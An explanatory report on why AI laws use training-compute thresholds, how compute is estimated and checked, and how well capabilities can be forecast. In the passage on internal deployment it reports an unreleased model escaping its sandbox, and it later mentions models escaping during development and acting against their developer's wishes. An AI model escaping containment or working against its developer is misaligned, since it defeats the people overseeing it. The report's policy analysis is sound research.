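# Measures known before deployment: why AI rules rely on training compute, and whether human control of institutions can be measured early

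## What does it mean for a measure to be known before deployment?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the largest models, this number has 26 digits or more. Since 2023, lawmakers have used it to decide which models are subject to special rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first such threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article. President Trump later revoked the order. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining frontier model*, and both states single out developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

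Lawmakers worry about what finished models do. California's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by its results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The EU act targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The usual reason given for starting from the size of a training run is that a developer can estimate it before the model exists. That reason is partly right, but how far it holds depends on which event "before" refers to and whose knowledge is meant.

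### The stages of a model's life

Before training a model, the developer chooses a design, decides how much data to use and reserves the chips, often tens of thousands of them for a leading model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a company spending on this scale has a strong incentive to estimate the run accurately. For the same reason, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say a company should estimate a model's training compute before the large run begins, for instance from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they will run, and allow the estimate to be off by up to 30%. At this point the company can only forecast the model's abilities and guess at the harm it might cause.

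The next stage is pre-training, the first large training run on general data. The Commission dates a model's life from the start of this run, although smaller experimental runs may come earlier. During the run, the developer watches the loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions, which falls fairly smoothly as compute grows. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a benchmark of simple arithmetic before performance rose well above chance at about 2×10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The developer can test a partly trained model, and so can begin to replace forecasts of its abilities with measurements during this stage.

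Post-training then shapes and strengthens the model through fine-tuning on particular tasks, reinforcement learning from people's ratings, or practice with tools. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Both the EU and California count post-training compute towards their thresholds, so a new model's final training compute is known only when this stage ends. By then the developer can also test something close to the finished product.

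A company's own staff usually work with a model before outsiders get it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that the system does real work but only inside the organisation that built it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on 7 April. During internal deployment, staff see how a model behaves with real tasks and real permissions, which a test can only imitate. Things can also go wrong at this stage. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment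 that should have contained it.

The California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Use by the developer's staff does not count, and neither does giving an outside evaluator access to test it. So a model can do months of work "before deployment". OpenAI also separates internal use from release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Its process goes from research to use by employees to release to outside users, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

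Some facts can be known only once a model is widely used, such as how many people rely on it and what goes wrong when they do. Outsiders can then contribute information too, and Kwon and Casper list user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. None of these exists for a model that stays inside the company. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

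Developers also keep improving models after release, so a test score from the day of release describes the model only as it was that day. The Commission treats the original company's later changes as part of the same model's life and expects the company to keep tracking total compute, because a model that starts below the threshold can cross it later.

### Inputs, capabilities and outcomes

An input measure records what goes into making something, such as compute, money or staff. A capability measure records what a finished or partly trained model can do, usually as a test result. An outcome measure records what happened in the world after the model was used, such as incidents, financial losses or a shift in who makes decisions. That shift is the difficult case when the concern is people's control over institutions.

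The law uses compute as a proxy, a measure that stands in for another that is harder to observe. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They describe a chain of imperfect correlations: compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk.

"Ex ante" means before an event and "ex post" means after it, so both terms depend on which event is meant. A test of a finished model is ex post relative to training but ex ante relative to release. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, early enough to act on. A lagging indicator moves, or is published, only after the change has happened. Delaney and colleagues give the example of detailed reports on how far an AI company has automated its own research, which could serve governments as a leading indicator of accelerating capabilities.

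These distinctions are separate, so a measure of outcomes can be early and leading. A drug trial, for example, measures effects on patients, which are outcomes, before the drug goes on sale. Kwon and Casper note that US drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. A result showing that a volunteer fell ill comes too late for that volunteer, but it can warn of harm to future customers before they take the drug.

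Information about inputs can also come late. For example, a company may publish what it spent on computing in its yearly accounts, months after the resulting models have gone on sale. A measure that is known early may also have no predictive value. A developer may choose a model's name before training starts, but the name doesn't predict what the model will do. Showing that compute is a leading indicator of ability therefore takes evidence beyond the fact that it is known early.

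### Notification, licensing and liability

How early a regulator needs a measure depends on the kind of rule. Every rule has a trigger, which is the condition that brings a model or a company under a legal duty. A notification rule requires a company to tell an authority about something it has planned or done, but not to get the authority's consent. Under the EU's notification rule, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it.

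A licensing rule forbids an action until an authority approves it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes new institutions and suggests that regulators could eventually apply such a rule to release, using independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model.

Liability holds whoever is responsible for a harm to account after it happens. It needs no measure in advance, so Heim and Koessler hold that tort and criminal law should not depend on compute thresholds. Compute could still be used as evidence in court. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* raises the possibility that the size of a training run bears on whether a developer should have foreseen the harm.

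### Four questions to ask of any measure

Calling a measure "known" does not specify when it is known, to whom, with what error, or who else can check it. California's SB 53 includes a similar list. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell, before it trains or deploys a model, that the law will cover it. It must also consider how simple that determination is and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

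| Measure | When is it known? | To whom first? | With what error? | Who can check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | As an estimate before training; as a count afterwards | The developer | Up to 30% under the EU guidelines | Firms that supply the computing power |
| Test score | As a forecast before training; as a result once there is a model to test | The developer | No standard margin; tests can miss abilities | Outsiders with access to the model |
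| Number of users | As a forecast before release; as a count afterwards | The company offering the model | Depends on who counts as a user | Auditors with access to company records |
| Recorded harm | After the harm, its discovery and a report | Victims, or whoever notices | Unreported cases and disputed causes | Investigators and courts |

"Known" in the first row mostly means known to the developer. The Commission learns of a planned training run from the company. Kwon and Casper stress that regulators can find out little for themselves about models in internal use. One federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but officials would already have to know which companies to investigate.

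The 30% margin matters mainly near the EU threshold. A company that estimates 8×10²⁴ FLOP may end up using 1.04×10²⁵, just over the threshold, and one that estimates 1.4×10²⁵ may finish just under it. This error is modest compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. But the margin covers only errors in counting compute. How much danger a given amount of compute produces is far less certain, and the guidelines don't quantify that uncertainty.

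Compute's main advantage is that it is easier to check than a test score. Heim and Koessler point out that a firm renting out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. This presumably helps less when a developer owns its data centres. Checking a test score requires access to the model, which usually means the developer's cooperation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot of such cooperation, in which four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, work in a secure environment on the company's premises.

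A model still in training has no users, so user numbers can't trigger rules before deployment. They can work well for services already on the market. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, uses a threshold of 45 million average monthly users to identify the very large online platforms that must assess their systemic risks.

### Before training and before deployment

Heim and Koessler list among compute's merits that it is "measurable before development and deployment". The phrase joins two claims of very different strength.

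A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so there are few alternatives to compute as a measure at that stage. Budgets and chip orders provide much the same information. Forecast test scores are a possible alternative, and the Commission accepts them as evidence from a company that wants to show its model will not be among the most advanced. But the guidelines give scaling analyses as an example of a source for these forecasts, and such analyses extrapolate from quantities like compute.

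Before deployment, by contrast, the developer has a model, test results and perhaps months of experience from its own staff. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A rule about release could therefore use a capability measure, as companies' own rules already do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Compute is still cheaper to measure than capability and easier for outsiders to verify, and its advocates add that a regulator needs some way to choose which developers' tests to examine. These are real advantages, but test scores are also known before release, so compute has no advantage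 over them in that respect.

If a model can escape or be stolen while still in the laboratory, a check at release comes too late. OpenAI's framework therefore requires safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further and called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The EU also requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks during development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes that duty from the disputed question of whether the act covers models used only internally. These rules apply earlier than a release licence, but a developer partway through training already has a model it can test, so compute's timing advantage is greatest before the run starts.

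The California law uses both dates. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, when there is hardly anything to test. Its transparency report on the model is not due until release. By then a large developer has test results to draw on, and it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

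## How is training compute estimated before a model exists?

A developer can estimate a training run's compute from the design of the model or from the chips that will train it. Both methods multiply a few planned quantities, so they work before training starts. A developer that knows all the quantities can check one estimate against the other.

### Estimating from the design

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. For these, the standard estimate is:

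training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually words or parts of words, that the model processes.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" takes two operations per parameter. A "backward pass" then works out how to reduce the error in the model's prediction. For each layer of the network, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result to do the same calculations for the previous layer. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add four, for a total of six.

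*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. A fuller calculation, which includes the compute used to relate each token to the others in the same text, gives 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP, a difference of about 6%. That extra compute grows with the length of the texts, and Llama trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula would be less accurate for a model trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more.

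Many models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, those used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, for example, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion for each token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

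### Estimating from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The manufacturer publishes each chip's peak speed, which depends on the number format. A chip typically handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the developer has to use the figure for the format it will train in. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

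Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities to know in advance. Erben and colleagues say it is usually 20% to 60% when training language models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. Developers can narrow the range with short trial runs.

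### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters, all of them active, and 20 trillion tokens of training data. The design gives:

6 × (3×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

The company has reserved 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the figure Epoch AI uses for Nvidia's H800. It expects 40% utilisation over 53 days, or about 4.58 million seconds. The hardware gives:

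20,000 × (9.89×10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (4.58×10⁶) ≈ 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP

The two estimates match because a developer would normally choose the length of the run to fit the design. Estimates for real models agree less well. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

The planned model would use 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and just over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) report about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶ as of April 2025.

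If post-training uses half as much compute as pre-training, it adds 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 5.4×10²⁵, which is still between the two thresholds. Post-training would have to use almost 1.8 times as much compute as pre-training to push this model past 10²⁶. Post-training compute matters much more for a model that starts just below a threshold. Pre-training that uses 8×10²⁴ FLOP is under the EU threshold, but the same 50% addition brings the total to 1.2×10²⁵, which is over it.

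The model's design can matter more than either. If the 300-billion-parameter model were a mixture of experts with 30 billion active parameters, pre-training would take 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP. Even with the extra 50%, the total would be below both thresholds.

### The Commission's method

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe both formulas but let a company use any method it believes will keep the result within the 30% margin. In the worked example, the true number could be between about 2.5×10²⁵ and 4.7×10²⁵. The company must document its assumptions and report its estimate to two significant digits.

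Erben and colleagues had recommended a stricter rule, under which companies would report both estimates and regulators would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean lies within about 18% of each. The Commission instead let companies choose the method. Because the two methods usually differ by more than the permitted error, a company near the threshold may have some room to choose the one whose estimate suits it better.

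*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a legal AI model from Thomson Reuters, uses the hardware method. The developers started from the Qwen model described above and counted the training compute they added at each stage, which came to 4.6×10²³ FLOP for the larger version. Based on measurements from a smaller model, they put utilisation at 85% for further pre-training and at 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning. The first figure is far above the usual range, and the other two carry uncertainties of 16 to 19 percentage points. If the developers had assumed 30% throughout, their total would have been less than half as large. This difference did not affect the model's legal status because the total was more than 20 times below the EU threshold, but close to the threshold it would have mattered far more than a 30% margin.

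The AI Act also requires a judgement about when a company knows that its model will meet the threshold, because the company then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission expects a notice once a company can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to meet the threshold, which can be before pre-training starts.

Erben and colleagues describe how this knowledge builds up:

| Before pre-training | What the developer knows |
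|---|---|
| 3 to 12 months | Approximate model size and the most compute available |
| 1 to 3 months | Architecture, amount of data and a preliminary training plan |
| 2 to 6 weeks | Results of small trial runs, which make the estimate more reliable |
| Up to 2 weeks | Final configuration and committed chips |

They considered the last of these stages the best time for notification, because by then the estimate is reliable and the company has not yet used most of the compute. But notification at that stage gives the regulator little warning. A company that commits its chips one week before a run could send its notice a week after the run starts and still meet the two-week deadline.

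### Which computation counts?

Both formulas require a decision about which work to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, counts more, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated fine-tuning separately, with its own threshold of 3×10²⁵.

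Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for counting only pre-training compute. The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. The Commission went further and told companies to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

| Computation | Heim and Koessler (2024) | Erben and colleagues (2025) | Commission (2025) |
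|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No | Only if the data depend on the model in training | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Failed experiments | No | No | No |
| Training a separate "teacher" model | No | No | No |

The Commission's rule on synthetic data also covers discarded samples. A company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. It does not have to count the compute used for safety tests or for training helper models that score the main model's answers.

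Heim and Koessler gave three reasons for leaving fine-tuning out of their count. The scaling laws that link compute to performance described pre-training, so they saw no empirical basis for a threshold on the combined total. They also thought it impractical to measure again after every round of fine-tuning, especially when other companies do the fine-tuning. Finally, fine-tuning used little compute, at most 14% of the pre-training amount in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model.

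The argument from size has become weaker, mainly because of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the total compute. They say they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

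OpenAI also shifted toward post-training. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that post-training had been a small part of total training compute and expanding it brought large gains, so companies spent their limited compute there.

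The highest reported shares come from Cursor, a company that makes coding software. Digital Applied, a consultancy's blog, reports that post-training for Cursor's Composer 1.5 used more compute than the pre-training of its base model. For Composer 2.5, Digital Applied (2026) cites an estimate by the training company DataCamp that Cursor's own work made up roughly 85% of the total. These are second-hand figures for specialised models, and Cursor's later work isn't all reinforcement learning. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes taking another developer's open model, Kimi K2.5, and continuing its pre-training on code before starting reinforcement learning.

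In the Thomson project, reinforcement learning took about 44% of the compute that the developers added, which excludes the original training of Qwen. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) made a controlled comparison by fitting a formula to many small training runs. It found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for models with 680 million. Leading models are hundreds of times larger, so the trend may not continue at the same rate. Still, the result weakens the objection that scaling laws cover only pre-training.

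This makes it hard to defend counting only pre-training compute for new models. An estimate that left out 20% of the total would still be within the Commission's margin, but one that left out half would not.

The practical objection is stronger, because thousands of companies fine-tune models that others built. To address this, the Commission exempts small changes by outsiders. A company that modifies another's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to *EU Commission – Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models under the AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick. If Digital Applied's figures are right, Composer 1.5 used well over a third.

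Counting reinforcement learning is also harder than counting pre-training. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the work into generating answers, scoring them and updating the model. The factor of 6 covers only tokens that the model learns from. If a model learns from a quarter of the text it generates, then for every four tokens generated, it spends about eight operations per parameter on generation and six on learning. The simple formula would count only six of those 14 operations and none of the scoring.

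AlphaGo Zero, an older Google DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, shows how large the gap can become. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4×10¹³ FLOP. Learning from that move took about 10¹¹ FLOP, roughly 500 times less. The hardware method counts both the search and the learning if they run on the developer's own chips.

### Why the plan and the result differ

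Hardware failures interrupted Llama 3's training about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%.

The company's decisions matter more. If the run in the worked example continues for 70 days instead of 53, it uses 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, and if the company stops it halfway, it uses 1.8×10²⁵. A company may also abandon part of a run and restart from an earlier saved copy. Chip records then include the abandoned work, but a count of the tokens behind the final model does not. Erben and colleagues would exclude the abandoned work. They also warn that some developers may move to continuous training, in which compute builds up over long periods with no single run to estimate.

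Under the Commission's rules, a company that trains a small model on a large model's answers doesn't count the compute used to train the large model, even though the small model benefits from it. The company does count the compute used to generate the answers if they are not public, but this amount is modest. At about two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens with a 300-billion-parameter model takes 6×10²³ FLOP, less than 2% of the pre-training compute in the worked example. If the answers come from a competitor's online service, the company may not know the model's size or the hardware it runs on, and has to guess.

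Even an accurate count of training compute covers only part of the compute a developer uses for research. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of AI companies' research and development compute. The official count excludes most of the rest, which includes experiments that may improve the next model.

### What outsiders can check

A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. In the worked example, 20,000 chips running at full speed for 53 days would perform 9.1×10²⁵ operations, so the provider could confirm that the run stayed below 10²⁶. It could also be fairly confident that the run passed 10²⁵, since only utilisation under about 11% would have kept it below that. For a more precise estimate, the provider would need to know the actual utilisation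 and separate training from other work on the same chips.

Some of this is visible before training starts, because the customer has to reserve the chips. But a developer could split its work among several providers or use its own data centres. Erben and colleagues also point out that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission may have no power to demand records.

Outside researchers can use the design formula when a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens. Sometimes they can tell from the parameter count alone whether a model is likely to be under a threshold. Qwen3.5 has 17 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 98 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest dataset in the Commission's examples has 36 trillion tokens, so the model probably stayed well under the threshold, although synthetic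 data and reinforcement learning could add to the total compute. Researchers can also estimate compute from test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher, but strong post-training can make these estimates misleading.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare a company's two estimates and treat a discrepancy of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. This is a very loose test, since the European and American thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. They acknowledge that the comparison cannot expose a company that falsifies both estimates consistently. To detect that, a regulator would need records from someone else, such as a cloud provider or a whistleblower, or direct access to the hardware.

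## How early can a model's capabilities be known?

The argument for compute thresholds rests partly on the claim that capabilities become known too late. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece in Transformer, proposes that regulators use compute to decide which models developers must test and then base any restrictions on the results. It objects that many other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after deployment, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Heim and Koessler want a first filter that regulators can apply easily and early, and in 2024 they thought this ruled out capability tests.

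A model's capabilities become known gradually. Before training, a developer can forecast the model's average prediction error fairly well and its scores on familiar tests roughly, but usually can't forecast when a new ability will appear. Tests during training and before release reveal much more, though they can miss abilities that users later find.

### Scaling laws

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. It gives every possible token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 10%, its loss would be −ln(0.10), or about 2.3. At 20%, the loss would be about 1.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so it would be 10 in the first case and 5 in the second. Some AI companies' leaders have proposed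 perplexity as a basis for limits on capability.

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as training compute grows. Developers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict the result of a large one. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this version:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, and a, b and c are numbers the developer estimates from the small runs. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The last term, c, is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes, because nobody can predict every next word in a text.

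Suppose c is 1.7, b is −0.05, and the first term equals 1.0 for a run of 10²² FLOP. The loss is then 2.70. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the first term by about 0.89, so the loss falls to 2.59 at 10²³ FLOP, 2.49 at 10²⁴, 2.41 at 10²⁵ and 2.33 at 10²⁶. Using 10,000 times as much compute lowers the loss by only 14%, but the loss falls steadily enough for a developer to extend the curve.

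Another version separates the size of the model from the amount of data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla, uses a formula that *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) writes as:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from limited model size, and the third is the loss from limited data. Since training compute is about 6ND, a developer can use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Two models with the same training compute can therefore have different losses, for instance if one is too large for the amount of data it was trained on.

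These forecasts are less reliable when the larger model uses far more compute than the small runs behind the forecast. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. Developers also need many well-tuned small runs to fit the formula, so an outsider who knows only the planned compute can't make the same forecast.

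### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tested this method on GPT-4. It fitted the first formula to runs that used up to 10,000 times less compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run started, without using any results from that run, and reported that the prediction was highly accurate.

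The company also tried to forecast a practical ability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in the language Python, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100%. Suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 10%, so that the left-hand side is 2.3, and each tenfold increase in compute halves that value. The typical pass rate would rise to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. A developer could predict the later pass rates from the first few.

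OpenAI made this forecast using models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

But the six groups left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI fitted the formula to the small models' pass rates, which it could not estimate for problems those models almost never solved. This is a serious limit for regulators, who worry most about abilities that earlier models lacked. OpenAI also acknowledged in the report that some abilities remained hard to predict. One example was "hindsight neglect", a test of whether a model can judge a past bet without being misled by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger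 ones had done worse on it, but GPT-4 did much better.

OpenAI registered the HumanEval forecasts before training ended and based them only on information available before training. So a company can have evidence about a model's capabilities at the same time as an estimate of its compute. Outsiders learned of these forecasts only after GPT-4 was finished. Even then, they learned more about the forecasts than about the compute, because OpenAI withheld the amount and showed it in the graphs only as a fraction of GPT-4's total.

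### The dispute over sudden abilities

Forecasting is easiest when performance improves steadily. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which it apparently did not. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities.

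GPT-3's arithmetic ability jumped at about 2×10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP, so the same ability appeared at different amounts of compute in different families of models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3×10²³ to 5×10²³ FLOP did substantially better.

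A negative result can mislead, as happened with Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed the test even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be responsible. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later succeeded at 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP, so more compute had been enough.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation in 2023. They argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model has to get L tokens right, and the probability of getting each one right is p, then its chance of getting the whole answer right is approximately:

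accuracy ≈ pᴸ

This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which the paper acknowledges is not quite true. For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a completely right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at every step, but the share of completely right answers barely changes at first and then rises quickly. That share grows by half a percentage point as token accuracy goes from 50% to 60%, and by 24 points as it goes from 80% to 90%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 200 questions, the model in the first row has about an 82% chance of scoring zero, so researchers could easily conclude that it lacks the ability.

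Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this explanation by having GPT-3 and related models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which give either full marks or nothing.

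Wei and colleagues had already considered whether strict scoring makes improvement look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved even while test scores stayed close to chance. They still considered strict scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because sudden improvement also appeared on tasks where a model only has to choose a category. Schaeffer's team replied that multiple-choice scores are all-or-nothing too. For LaMDA, some of these jumps disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

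Later work found jumps in performance that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. Performance began to improve once pre-training loss fell below a certain level, and this turning point remained under the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained to add numbers, in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous measure of error. If large models behave the same way, two runs with identical plans could produce models with different abilities, and developers could at best predict the probability that an ability will appear.

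*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. This seems right. The 2023 paper showed that a sudden rise in a test score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but it did not show that every ability develops smoothly.

Even when an ability improves smoothly, the all-or-nothing result may be the one that matters. A cyberattack with ten necessary steps fails if any step fails. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, makes a similar point about general AI capabilities and warns that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. A forecaster who knows the right measure in advance may still be unable to predict the result precisely. If the forecast success rate for each of the ten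 steps is 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 87% to 93%, the chance of completing all ten ranges from 25% to 48%.

Developers still take the possibility of sudden change seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists it as a limitation of the company's assessment of whether its models might act against Anthropic's wishes.

### Why test scores are hard to forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, for a reason unrelated to long answers. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a test score, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

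The calculation begins with the probability that the model gives to the right answer among everything it might write next. A program then compares this with the probabilities of the other answer choices and marks the model right if the correct answer has the highest one. The score therefore depends on the wrong answers too. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, so it gets the question right. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it gets the question wrong, even though its probability for the right answer is twice as high.

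On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the researchers calculated how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. For the logarithm of the right answer's probability, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other choices, only 40% did. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The Brier score makes some sudden jumps disappear, but it did not restore the lost predictability.

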